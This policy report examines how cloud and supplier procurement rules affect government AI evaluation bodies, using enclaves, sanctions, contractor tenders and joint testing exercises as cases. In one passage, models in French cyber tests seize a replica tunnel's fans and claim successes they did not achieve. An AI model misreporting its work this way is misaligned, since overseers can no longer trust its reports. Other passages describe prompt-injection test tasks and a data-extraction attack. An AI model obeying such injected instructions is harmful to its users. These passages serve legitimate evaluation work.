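In 2026, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and other outside partners tested a small Gemini model inside an enclave on Google's cloud (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Google sent in the weights and the testers sent in their prompts, both over encrypted connections. The code ran only after both sides had approved it. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers couldn't see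 the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the answers.

Google was both the host and the developer under test, and the testers still had to trust it in several ways:

- Some of Google's code for running the model stayed secret, so nobody outside could check all of it.
- Google's own services signed and verified the record of what the enclave was running.
- Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system from its source code and get an identical copy to compare.

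The private auditor AVERI, one of the testers, knew about the secret code and accepted the arrangement. The arrangement was still a clear improvement on an ordinary API, because Google would have had to deliberately subvert the system to read the prompts.

A domestic cloud company could remove part of the conflict by hosting the enclave, provided the developer agreed to send its weights there. The method also has to work for much larger models. The pilot used one GPU with 80 GB of memory, whereas a trillion-parameter model needs a cluster. An earlier trial by OpenMined with staff from AISI and Anthropic used the 2019 model GPT-2 and five sample questions on Microsoft's cloud. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes that trial and warns that in a large cluster the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal information about the model. The GPT-2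 trial took 28 minutes, and the two sides spent about 27 of them agreeing on what to run. Evaluators who have only a few days with a model would need to settle much of that beforehand.

### When a supplier cuts off a public body

Turobov warns that American sanctions, export controls and cloud contracts can all be used to cut off foreign customers' access. In the best-known case, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, on 6 February 2025. *Life under sanctions* cites an Associated Press report that Khan then lost access to his Microsoft account and moved to a Swiss email provider.

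It is still unclear who disconnected him. Microsoft (2025) said that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process leading to the disconnection, and that it had never suspended its services to the court as a whole. The company later told a British parliamentary committee that the decision had been the ICC's, not its own. It then apologised for an inaccuracy in that evidence and asked for a correction, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. The British government declined to comment, citing Microsoft's denial, in Parallel Parliament's *Microsoft* (2025). By the end of October the court was moving away from Microsoft, as the University of Reading's *ICC's Microsoft break is significant break from US tech* (2025) discusses.

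The case shows that American sanctions can cause an official of a foreign public body to lose an account, regardless of who disabled it. It did not involve a cloud company shutting down a whole institution, but losing even one account could do an evaluation body a lot of harm if the account belonged to the person who ran its tests.

A supplier can also cut off service under its own rules. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after press reports that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Evaluators do nothing comparable, but they write attack code and ask about pathogens, which a supplier's terms may forbid. They would be wise to get written permission from any supplier, domestic or foreign.

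The June directive withdrew Anthropic's models but left Amazon's cloud running. No evaluation body is publicly known to have lost its cloud for political reasons. If AISI lost access to Amazon's cloud, its sandboxes would stop running, and rebuilding them elsewhere could easily take longer than the time it gets to test an unreleased model.

*Microsoft says it will 'vigorously' contest any government orders* (Chan, 2025) reports that Microsoft has promised to fight any order to halt its European cloud operations and to arrange continuity if it loses. The promise has some value, but customers can't test it in advance. A domestic supplier would better protect the evaluator against a foreign order, though it could still go bankrupt or run out of GPUs. A cheaper option is for the evaluator to keep copies of its prompts and transcripts in its own country and a small working sandbox with a second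 supplier, which would protect against most of these failures without moving everything.

### Cloud companies with stakes in developers

The big cloud companies have invested heavily in the developers that evaluators test. By the end of 2025, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and was its main cloud supplier. Google had also invested in Anthropic, and it owns Google DeepMind. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI, which had committed to buying $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. So when AISI tests Claude from its platform on AWS, the company hosting the test has a financial interest in the result.

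The host probably can't do much with that interest. It can see how many machines AISI rents, when they are busy and roughly how much traffic goes to each developer, and it might guess from this that a new model is coming. If Nitro works as Amazon describes, Amazon's staff can't read the test itself. When AISI tests Claude, Anthropic already sees the prompts. The information the host sees is more sensitive when AISI tests a competitor's model or runs an open-weight model on the same cloud. In the open-weight case, no developer would otherwise see the test.

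Amazon could in theory raise prices, refuse extra capacity or shut AISI out, but it would risk its reputation with every government customer to protect one investment. No cloud company is publicly known to have interfered with an evaluation in this way. Amazon's stake also didn't stop its researchers from finding the weakness in Fable 5 that prompted the June directive. A developer has much more leverage over an evaluator because it can refuse access to its next model. Anthropic's promise to supply CAISI with computing gives the company a second source of leverage.

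If the concern is a conflict of interest, excluding suppliers with a stake in the developer under test, whatever their nationality, would make more sense than requiring domestic ones. That rule would allow an American cloud company with no such stake and exclude some domestic companies. In France, Mistral both develops models and sells computing, and the state investment bank Bpifrance is one of its shareholders. If a requirement to buy French led INESIA to test a Mistral model on Mistral's own machines, the conflict would be worse than the one AISI has with Amazon.

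A public supercomputer such as Isambard-AI has no shareholders, but the British government, which helps pay for it, also runs AISI and funds British AI companies through the Sovereign AI Unit. A minister who had just put public money into a British developer might not welcome an AISI report that its model was dangerous.

### What AISI found in its own cloud

In 2026 AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for weaknesses in its research platform. The models worked on a staging copy, which had the same defences as the real platform but no real data. AISI assumed the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access, for example as a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen account.

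Several models found serious flaws that AISI hadn't known about. One flaw let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. A model found it using under £150 in tokens, and the whole project used under £1,000. AISI says the flaws also applied to the real platform and that it has fixed them. A basic commercial alarm system detected none of the agents' activity, although a more advanced one detected some.

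The token bill leaves out staff time, which probably cost more. When the models only read AISI's source code, they reported many problems that were minor or impossible to exploit, and experienced engineers had to sort through them. An attacker can skip much of that work by trying each idea until one succeeds.

The flaws lay mostly in how AISI had set up access and isolation on Amazon's cloud, and it could have made similar mistakes on a British one. Moving might weaken security for a while, because AISI's engineers would be configuring a system they know less well. AISI could repeat the exercise every month for about £12,000 a year in tokens, plus staff time, which is probably a better use of money than changing supplier.

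### Large providers or domestic ones

Large providers have security teams and custom hardware that a small domestic company would struggle to match, but they are also much bigger targets. In 2023 Chinese hackers got into US government email accounts through Microsoft, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2024) later questioned Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, about the company's security failures. On the day of the hearing, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had earlier dismissed a warning about a different flaw because it feared losing government business, according to Tech Policy Press' *TRANSCRIPT*. The 2023 breach happened even though Microsoft was a domestic supplier to the US government and had enormous expertise.

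An evaluator should weigh expertise against foreign control according to whom it most needs to keep out. AISI already shares many of its findings with CAISI, so a US order to hand over its data would usually reveal less than a theft by China or Russia would. AISI has good reason to prefer whichever supplier is hardest to hack and to keep its most sensitive material on government machines.

American legal powers are a greater risk to the AI Office because it can fine American developers, and the US government might want to know what evidence it has. A control requirement makes more sense for the Office's enforcement files than for its ordinary tests. Storing the files also doesn't take hundreds of GPUs, so a small European cloud could hold them if its security were good enough.

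## Whether the rules narrow the pool of staff and contractors

Purchasing rules seem to have done little so far to narrow the pool of people who test AI for governments. The EU AI Office chose an American non-profit to lead its work on weapons risks, and AISI hired a French organisation to review its methods. Low public-sector pay and nationality rules for government employees probably exclude more people than purchasing rules do. Purchasing rules could narrow the pool more in future, because the European Commission already applies a much stricter supplier rule to some other AI testing.

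### Employers, employees and pay

Suppose an American virologist wants to work on the AI Office's tests. The Commission normally employs only EU citizens, so it would have to make an exception to hire her. Her nationality would matter much less if she worked for a contractor, unless the work needed a security clearance. But a rule about where the contractor is based or who controls it could still exclude her employer. She might also turn down both jobs because an AI company pays far more.

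For a candidate who lacks EU citizenship and a security clearance, only the rule about her employer is a procurement mandate. Exempting evaluators from such mandates would not change her citizenship, clearance status or pay.

### The AI Office's €9.08 million tender

In 2025 the AI Office sought contractors to help it assess the risks of general-purpose models and monitor developers' compliance with the AI Act. Bids were due on 25 August, and the money came from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU technology fund, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). The budgets below come from *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025), a post by someone who works for a company that helps organisations bid for EU contracts.

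| Lot | Subject | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | €1.8 million |
| 2 | Cyberattacks and hacking tools | €2 million |
| 3 | Loss of control over autonomous or deceptive AI | €1.8 million |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation of people | €1.2 million |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination and threats to free speech | €1.2 million |
| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million |

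The official notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists similar tasks for the first five lots. Contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause harm and what level of risk should trigger concern. They then write new tests that only the Commission may see and fit existing public tests into the same framework. They also brief the Office on new developments and carry out harder studies on request, such as measuring how much a model helps a person with a dangerous task.

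Lot 6 covers software, support for cloud infrastructure, and methods for running many kinds of benchmark, especially those in which an agent uses a browser or an operating system. This overlaps with Inspect, which AISI already gives away.

If the budget for lot 1 is spread over three years, it comes to €600,000 a year. Six organisations share it, so each would receive an average of €100,000 a year, roughly enough for one experienced specialist.

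### Who won, and which rule let them in

*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026) names three members of the winning group for lot 1: FAR.AI, SecureBio and SaferAI. GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp are subcontractors. SecureBio (2026) describes all six organisations as consortium members, but the distinction between members and subcontractors affects who was allowed to take part.

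Two of the three full members, including the leader, are from outside the EU. FAR.AI is in Berkeley, California, and SecureBio is in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The third, SaferAI, is in Paris. Of the three subcontractors, GovAI is British and the other two appear to be American.

The World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, which both the United States and Britain have joined, most likely let them in. The same Commission department later wrote specifications for two chatbots that would answer questions about EU digital law. Those specifications open bidding to anyone established in a country that has ratified the agreement. They also exempt subcontractors from the rules on access, provided that bidders don't use subcontracting to get around those rules.

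The AI safety tender probably had the same standard wording. In a comment under the post, SamuelK quotes a passage that exempts subcontractors in the same way, though it seems to come from an AI-written summary of the tender. If so, FAR.AI and SecureBio relied on the trade agreement, while GovAI didn't need it. FAR.AI could also have bid through a European subsidiary, but it doesn't mention one.

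The consultancy Technopolis Group won the work on sociotechnical risks, which runs to the end of 2028. Its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford, so this team also has members from outside the EU.

For a small organisation, the paperwork may be a bigger obstacle than its nationality. In a 2025 post, SamuelK complained that AI tenders kept going to the same consultants, who knew the procedures but little about AI, because specialist groups weren't applying. SamuelK wrote that an organisation with fewer than 15 people needs a partner, and that every bidder needs at least one significant earlier project. SamuelK's employer benefits if more groups bid, but the advice about partners fits the result for lot 1, where several specialist organisations combined.

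### A stricter rule the Commission already uses

Other Digital Europe money is much harder for Americans to get. The European Commission's *Digital Europe Work Programme 2025* (2026) generally limits participation to organisations in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and countries with an association agreement, such as Ukraine and Türkiye. Neither the United States nor Britain is on the list.

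Some projects also fall under Article 12(6) of the programme's regulation, which restricts participation on security grounds. A foreign-owned company established in the EU can still qualify if it meets certain conditions. The people doing the work may need a security clearance from a member state.

The Commission applies this article to a €16 million project for new facilities where European companies can test AI products in realistic conditions. It reasons that the operators will see confidential information about the products, some of it probably related to security. The same reasoning applies at least as well to the AI Office's contractors, since the winners of lot 1 will write secret tests about weapons. It is therefore a little odd that an American group could lead that work but could not run one of the test facilities.

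The difference may just come from the legal form, since the testing facilities are funded by grants and the AI Office was buying a service. But the Commission can also restrict purchases under the programme, and has done so for a €52.9 million purchase of software that connects European clouds and data-sharing systems.

If the Commission applied Article 12(6) to a repeat of lot 1, FAR.AI and SecureBio could not bid because they are American, and SaferAI would be the only full member left. SecureBio plans to adapt its existing virology test for the Commission, write new ones, and measure how well human experts do on them. A European institute could learn to do this, but probably not quickly. The easiest way to comply might be for a European organisation to lead the bid and hire SecureBio as a subcontractor, if the rule still exempted subcontractors and SecureBio's staff could get any clearance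 they needed.

There is a reasonable case for some restriction. SecureBio had an earlier contract with CAISI, so the same organisation writes biological tests for the American government and for a European regulator of American companies. The Commission wants its new tests to stay private. It could protect them through confidentiality terms and separate teams, or keep the most sensitive questions for European staff, and still use SecureBio for other work.

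### What CADA would change

CADA would probably leave a future version of lots 1 to 5 open to Americans. The bill covers purchases of cloud services and AI systems, while those lots are mostly for expert work. Its EU citizenship requirement at the upper assurance levels applies to the cloud provider's staff, so it would not stop an American from writing test questions that run on a European cloud.

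Lot 6 could be different because the contractor might supply the cloud service itself, which would then need recognition at level 1 or higher. If the contractor only helped the AI Office set up a cloud that the Office had bought separately, the contractor's nationality would matter much less. The bill's points for European added value might also apply if the testing software counted as an AI system.

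Procurement rules can restrict a contractor's tools without excluding foreign contractors. The chatbot specifications allow American companies to bid but prefer European language models, such as Mistral's, where they are technically suitable. An American company could therefore win the contract and have to build its product on a French model. A similar clause in an evaluation contract would affect the contractor's graders and simulators but not its staff.

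### Outside evaluators for AISI and CAISI

AISI has shown few signs of preferring British-owned suppliers when buying outside help. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records a £5 million contract, more than lots 2 and 3 of the EU tender combined. Only suppliers on a government purchasing list could compete, but AISI still received 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized enterprises. Quality counted for 70% of the score, price for 20% and social value for 10%.

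The winner was Rethink Priorities UK, the British arm of an American research organisation. AISI also gave RAND Europe, which has an American parent, a six-month contract worth £348,959 to develop ways of monitoring AI risks to critical infrastructure (DSIT, 2026). Both suppliers have British addresses, so they would meet a location requirement, but a strict control requirement might exclude them.

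The contract with SaferAI better illustrates what AISI could lose under a domestic rule. DSIT's *Justification* (2025) shows that AISI paid the Paris organisation £63,542.92 to review its methods of assessing risk. DSIT awarded the contract without a competition because, it said, only SaferAI could provide the service for technical reasons. Buyers sometimes give that reason for convenience, but if DSIT was right, a rule requiring a British supplier would have left AISI with nobody to hire for the review.

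SaferAI now also works for the AI Office, and SecureBio has worked for both CAISI and the AI Office. So few organisations seem to have this expertise that governments share suppliers. If each government reserved its contracts for domestic organisations, larger governments might still find suppliers, but a small institute could struggle to find anyone who had written a serious biological or cyber test before.

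CAISI is in a stronger position because many of the specialists are American. The General Services Administration's draft contract clause would restrict which AI systems its contractors could use, not the nationality of the people they employ.

Britain may yet adopt a domestic rule for some testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that certain uses of AI, especially in critical infrastructure, will need "sovereign assurance" from British firms that meet a high standard. They want AISI to help write the requirements and the national accreditation service to certify the firms. This could eventually give AISI more British contractors to choose from, but in the short run those firms would compete with AISI for the same people.

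### Pay, nationality and clearance

AISI's job adverts in 2025 offered technical staff between about £65,000 and £145,000. AISI could afford to pay its best researchers more, since paying 150 people the top salary would cost £21.75 million, about a third of the £66 million it receives each year. But it would have to justify the higher pay within the civil service.

The British civil service must normally hire through fair and open competition, which can be slow, but the Civil Service Commission can approve exceptions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri link AISI's success in attracting technical staff to the commission's support for urgent and specialist recruitment. They also call those staff AISI's "most critical asset" and warn against overstretching them.

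Nationality rules differ among the three bodies. The British civil service is normally open to British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and some Europeans, and AISI's adverts have encouraged people of other nationalities to apply anyway. AISI also prefers its staff to be eligible for a counter-terrorist check, and even that usually requires about three years' residence in Britain. CAISI is part of the US federal government, where most permanent jobs go only to US citizens and ordinary salaries are capped at just under $200,000.

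Money is also a problem for the national authorities that help enforce the EU's AI Act, and removing a purchasing rule would not help. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who helped draft the act, said in 2025 that most member states were "almost broke" and losing technical experts to better-paying companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

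These limits on staff make contractors more valuable. The AI Office can't easily employ an American virologist, but it can pay SecureBio for her work, and SecureBio can set her salary. A control requirement for contractors would close one of the main ways around the hiring rules. It could do real damage in a body that relies on outside experts, even if it looks harmless in one that has plenty of its own.

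### Whether poor tools drive staff away

Some technical staff might leave if a mandate took away the tools they like. Under a British origin requirement, for example, AISI's engineers might have to replace Claude Code with something weaker. People who have already accepted a pay cut to work for the government might not put up with worse tools too. But many of them presumably joined for the mission and for the chance to test unreleased models, and a different coding assistant wouldn't change either.

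Zenner and Cavanaugh and Camilleri discuss pay as a factor in recruitment, but not tools. AISI's success in hiring doesn't settle whether the rules narrow the pool either, because AISI has been free to use American models and an American cloud. Its success shows that a public body with good tools can attract good people on lower pay, but not how many would come if the tools were bad.

The closest thing to a test of whether these rules narrow the pool was the short-lived federal ban on Anthropic's products. It isn't clear whether anyone at CAISI or another evaluation body has resigned over a restriction like this. Any CAISI engineer who lost Claude could have switched to another strong American model for those few weeks, an option that a European evaluator under a permanent origin requirement would not have.

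Resignations alone would also be a poor measure in teams this small. If a body with 50 engineers normally loses 10 a year and worse tools raise that to 12, nobody could distinguish the increase from chance. The body would learn more by asking candidates why they turned down offers and asking engineers how much time they lose to the approved tools.

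## What bodies in other countries show

France restricts its public bodies' choice of cloud for sensitive work more than Japan, Singapore or Canada do, yet its evaluation institute published a substantial report on AI hacking in December 2026. When Anthropic let AISI evaluate Claude Mythos in April, no other body outside the United States got the same chance, including several that can rent American clouds. So evaluation is possible under a strict rule, and a loose rule isn't enough to secure early access to frontier models. It is hard to conclude much more, because the bodies also differ in funding, age, legal powers and closeness to the developers.

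### France's institute and its strict cloud rule

France's INESIA opened on 31 January 2025 as a partnership of four existing bodies (LNE, 2025). Its members are the national metrology laboratory LNE, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer-science institute Inria, and PEReN, a team of data specialists who help French regulators. France didn't create a new legal entity, so INESIA presumably tests models on its members' machines and buys through their purchasing departments.

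INESIA's age therefore understates its experience a little. LNE had already carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over 15 years, though in fields such as image processing and robotics, which take different skills from testing a frontier model. INESIA published its first work on 7 December 2026, according to Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026), 22 months after it opened. AISI published its first results after about six months.

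According to ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA*, the French work covers cyberattacks, AI agents, sensitive knowledge of biology and chemistry, and the positions models take on contested public narratives. The cyber report is the most relevant here. In *L'ANSSI a confié un tunnel routier et le noyau Linux*, Boero (2026) describes tests involving flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system on most servers), a forged signature, and a replica of a road tunnel. Models took control of the replica's fans, but they also claimed successes they hadn't achieved.

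The French duty to use SecNumCloud clouds should cover data such as methods for attacking a tunnel, but it didn't stop the work. One likely reason is that the duty applies to commercial cloud services, so a state body can avoid it by using its own machines. France has done this before, in a joint exercise in 2025 where it ran a complete set of agent tests on a model it hosted itself. The cyber report would be stronger evidence if it included closed American models, which are the ones the duty makes awkward to test.

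The French bodies also make some of their own tools. On the same day, ANSSI, Inria, PEReN and the data-protection authority CNIL released PANAME, an open-source library that attacks a model to test whether it has memorised personal data. Lausson (2026), in *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*, recalls that ChatGPT once leaked data when users made it repeat the word "poem". PANAME would satisfy a French origin requirement, and other countries can use it too.

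A lack of money could explain the slow start at least as well as the cloud rule does. INESIA's budget is unknown. Inria has a research programme on AI evaluation worth €13.5 million, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026), but that total is less than a fifth of what AISI receives in a year.

### Purchasing rules in five other countries

India has the most elaborate preference of the five. Under its 2017 Make in India order, a central-government buyer normally can't open a contract below 2 billion rupees to bidders worldwide, and a supplier with less than 20% local content can't bid for it. A supplier with at least 50% local content may also win by matching the lowest bid if its own was no more than 20% higher. For example, if a supplier with 30% local content makes the lowest bid, at 100 million rupees, a rival with 60% local content that bid 115 million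 can win by lowering its price to 100 million.

The buyer pays no premium under this rule, but it may get its second choice. An American specialist such as SecureBio would struggle even to bid for a small contract. India is less strict about cloud services. It requires approved providers to keep government data in India, and American hyperscalers have qualified.

South Korean public bodies must use cloud services that have a national security certificate, and certified services must run on machines in the country. By 2025 Microsoft, Google and Amazon had earned the certificate, but only at the lowest of three levels. Japan keeps a register of cloud services that have passed a security assessment, and foreign providers can join it. Singapore's government runs many of its systems on American clouds.

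Canada introduced a Buy Canadian policy in December 2025, at first for contracts of C$25 million or more. Its institute gets about C$10 million a year, so it would rarely if ever sign a contract that large.

| Body | Domestic preference | Computing | Models it has run | Yearly budget | Published technical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INESIA (France) | Qualified cloud for sensitive data | Some self-hosting, otherwise unknown | Several in its cyber tests, one in a joint exercise | Unknown | Cyber report, PANAME, joint exercises |
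| India | Local content; government data in India | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Tools from funded projects |
| South Korea | Certified cloud, with machines in the country | Unknown | One closed and six open-weight models, all unnamed | Unknown | Joint exercises |
| Japan | Security register open to foreign firms | Unknown | Those in its own tests for the second joint exercise | Unknown | Red-teaming guide, joint exercises |
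| Singapore | None that clearly affects it | Own testing software; machines mostly unknown | Mistral Large, Gemma 2, a small Gemini model and others | Unknown | Led parts of all three joint exercises |
| Canada | Canadian suppliers for large contracts | Unknown | None on record in the joint exercises | C$10 million | Language and cyber analysis in joint exercises |
| AISI (Britain), for comparison | None that binds it | Mostly Amazon's cloud | More than 30 | £66 million | Extensive |

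Only the Mythos case has enough public information to compare the bodies' access before release. The EU's cloud bill wasn't in force, so it can't explain why ENISA had to wait until September for Mythos 5. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra by then. Both models were already out.

### Governments that pay for models their institutes may judge

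In India, one government programme, the IndiaAI Mission, supports both the national models and the institute that might test them. The mission has 103.7 billion rupees (about US$1.2 billion) over five years, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India's Big AI Build*. In January 2025 the government announced an AI Safety Institute that the mission would incubate. At the same event it announced more than 18,000 GPUs from approved suppliers, according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025).

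In September 2025 Aryan reported in the Business Standard that the government had chosen eight more developers to build national models under the mission. Four state-backed models, from Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani and Socket, appeared at India's AI summit in February 2026, according to Tech Observer.

Universities and companies carry out the institute's projects through a hub. The government's announcement, NeGD (2025), calls for "indigenous" research based on Indian datasets. AI Spectrum India's *India selects five nationwide projects to strengthen safe and trusted AI* lists work on deepfake detection, forensics and gender bias, as well as Anvil, a tool for attacking and evaluating language models. These are tools, and India doesn't seem to have published a safety assessment of a national model. If it did, the mission would be reporting on a model it had funded. A company could also work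 on safety projects for the institute while the mission funded its model.

South Korea has a similar problem. In August 2025 its government chose five teams to compete to build national models, and it supplies them with GPUs and data. The country's AI safety institute is part of ETRI, a state-funded research institute. If the safety institute found one of the models unsafe, the finding would embarrass the ministry that supports both the institute and the teams.

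France's conflict of interest is more commercial. The Directorate General for Enterprises, which promotes French industry, steers INESIA jointly with the national security secretariat. The armed forces have a framework agreement with Mistral, whose models will run on France's own systems, according to TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal*.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has also urged France not to let Mythos scan the army's code. He claimed that Mistral's own models could find the same vulnerabilities, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France*. INESIA would be a natural choice to test this claim, and either result could affect a French company's sales.

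None of this proves that an institute has gone easy on a national model. The stakes are also lower when that model lags behind the frontier, because it is less likely to have the most dangerous abilities and an honest test would often be reassuring anyway. Merchant observes that France and Canada have invested heavily in Mistral and Cohere, yet both companies are falling further behind. The conflict of interest matters more for weak safeguards, leaked personal data or political bias, which a mediocre model can easily have.

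The conflict comes mainly from subsidies, which a government can pay without a purchasing mandate. But an origin requirement would make the conflict worse. If departments may use only two approved domestic models, a report that one is unsafe halves the government's options.

A fairly cheap remedy is for countries to test each other's models. They have done so once, perhaps unintentionally, in a joint exercise in 2025 in which Singapore tested Mistral Large and French staff checked and analysed the answers in French.

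### What the joint exercises achieved

The international network of evaluation bodies has published three joint testing exercises. The Korea AI Safety Institute summarises the first two, and Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report on the third in *International Joint Testing Exercise*.

| Exercise | Languages | Models tested | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | 14 | Llama 3.1 405B | Much better results in English than in Yoruba or Swahili |
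| Second, February 2025 | 10 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | The automatic grader disagreed with people more than 5% of the time in six languages |
| Third, July 2025 | 9 | Two unnamed models as agents, plus two open models in cyber tests | Agents did much worse than chatbots had, and graders were less reliable |

In the third exercise, each agent got 156 tasks per language. Some tasks asked for outright fraud. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file or web page containing hidden malicious instructions, and some were vague enough that a careless agent might leak private information. Singapore ran the main tests, and native speakers at the institutes judged the results.

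The larger, closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average across languages, and the smaller, open one passed 23%. In the previous exercise, which used conversations, the best pass rates were around 99%. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't complete it, so not every failure reflects dangerous behaviour. With 156 tasks, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so small differences between languages mean little.

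Two language models graded the same transcripts. One disagreed with human graders in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23–41%. The models were usually too lenient, and they tended to do worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An institute that buys the best American grader would therefore still need people who speak the language. No Indian institute took part because India wasn't a member, although the exercise tested two Indian languages.

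South Korea tested 11 randomness settings, with five runs at each, and found no significant effect on safety. France rewrote the grader's instructions so that the grader no longer had to infer the type of task, which the testers already knew. Both are small improvements, but other institutes can use them without repeating the work.

Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the cyber tests, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms. They gave each model ten attempts per task and found that uncertainty stopped falling after about five. A body with little money could roughly halve its computing bill by stopping there. The two models gained almost nothing from token budgets above 1 million, but AISI's newer tests show frontier models still improving at 50 million.

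### Whether pooling can replace national capacity

A country can get useful results from these exercises without running any models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports to record what each of the ten members did.

| Member | Exercises with a recorded role | Exercises it led or co-led | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
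| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Britain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Kenya's staff wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and Singapore ran them on its platform. This got Kenya's local concerns into an international test. But Singapore supplied the scoring guides and led the analysis, and there is no sign that Kenya could have repeated the test alone.

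Adan and colleagues argue that a body in this position has very little independence, however much it contributes. This is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They also warn that the reports may leave out some members' work, and that Canada may have chosen its role. Still, if Singapore had lost interest in studying fraud, Kenya would apparently have had no machines of its own to continue the work. India might eventually help, because its technology minister has talked of sharing GPUs with some countries in the global South.

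A strict location requirement covering test data would have kept Kenya's tasks out of Singapore unless it exempted partner institutes. Such an exemption would carry very little risk for made-up fraud tasks, but governments would be much warier of sharing prompts about biological weapons.

The joint exercises mostly substituted for language skills, test-writing and some computing. They can't substitute for a developer's permission, and nothing suggests that any of the models were unreleased. They have also been irregular. There were three in the nine months to July 2025, but Adan and colleagues found no later one when they checked in October 2026. Some cooperation has continued in smaller groups. AISI and CAISI, for example, jointly tested Kimi K3.

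### Why a handful of cases can't isolate the effect

Suppose someone scored the seven bodies in the first table for quality and tried to explain the scores by purchasing rule, budget, age, legal powers and closeness to developers. A simple statistical model would need six numbers, one for each factor and one for the starting level. Seven scores would leave only one spare observation to check the model against, so almost any explanation would fit.

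The possible explanations for a body's effectiveness also tend to occur together. AISI has loose purchasing rules, but it also has the largest known budget, an early start, and an office in the same city as Google DeepMind, from which it hired staff. Herbie Bradley, who helped set it up, told CEPA that its success came from early political will, "freedom to operate, funding, and attracting top talent". Freedom to operate might include freedom to buy what it wanted, but Bradley doesn't say so, and any of the other three factors could have been enough.

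Comparing similar bodies is more informative. Canada and Australia are both close American allies without a frontier developer, and neither had a purchasing rule in 2025 that would obviously have kept its testers off American clouds. Canada already had a funded institute, while Australia only announced its own that November. Yet Australia ran models in both of that year's exercises and Canada ran them in neither. Procurement probably didn't cause this difference, so other factors can greatly affect what a body does.

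France is the strongest evidence against the claim that a strict procurement rule makes an evaluation body technically weak. It ran models in the third exercise, while Japan, which has looser rules, has no recorded runs. But France might have done more, or published sooner, without its cloud rule. Testing this would require comparing it with a body that had the same staff and funding under a different law.

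The cases suggest that a strict cloud rule need not prevent serious technical work, and that freedom to buy American is not enough to get early access. They are also consistent with budget and relations with developers mattering more than purchasing rules, but several other explanations fit about as well.

Following one body through a change in its rules would be a much better test. If the EU adopts its cloud bill, the AI Office will probably have similar legal powers and many of the same staff a year before and a year after the rules apply. It could start recording now how long it waits for GPUs, what each test costs and how many tokens each attempt gets. New models would still change what a test requires, so it would help to rerun a few old tests on the same open-weight model after the rules take effect.
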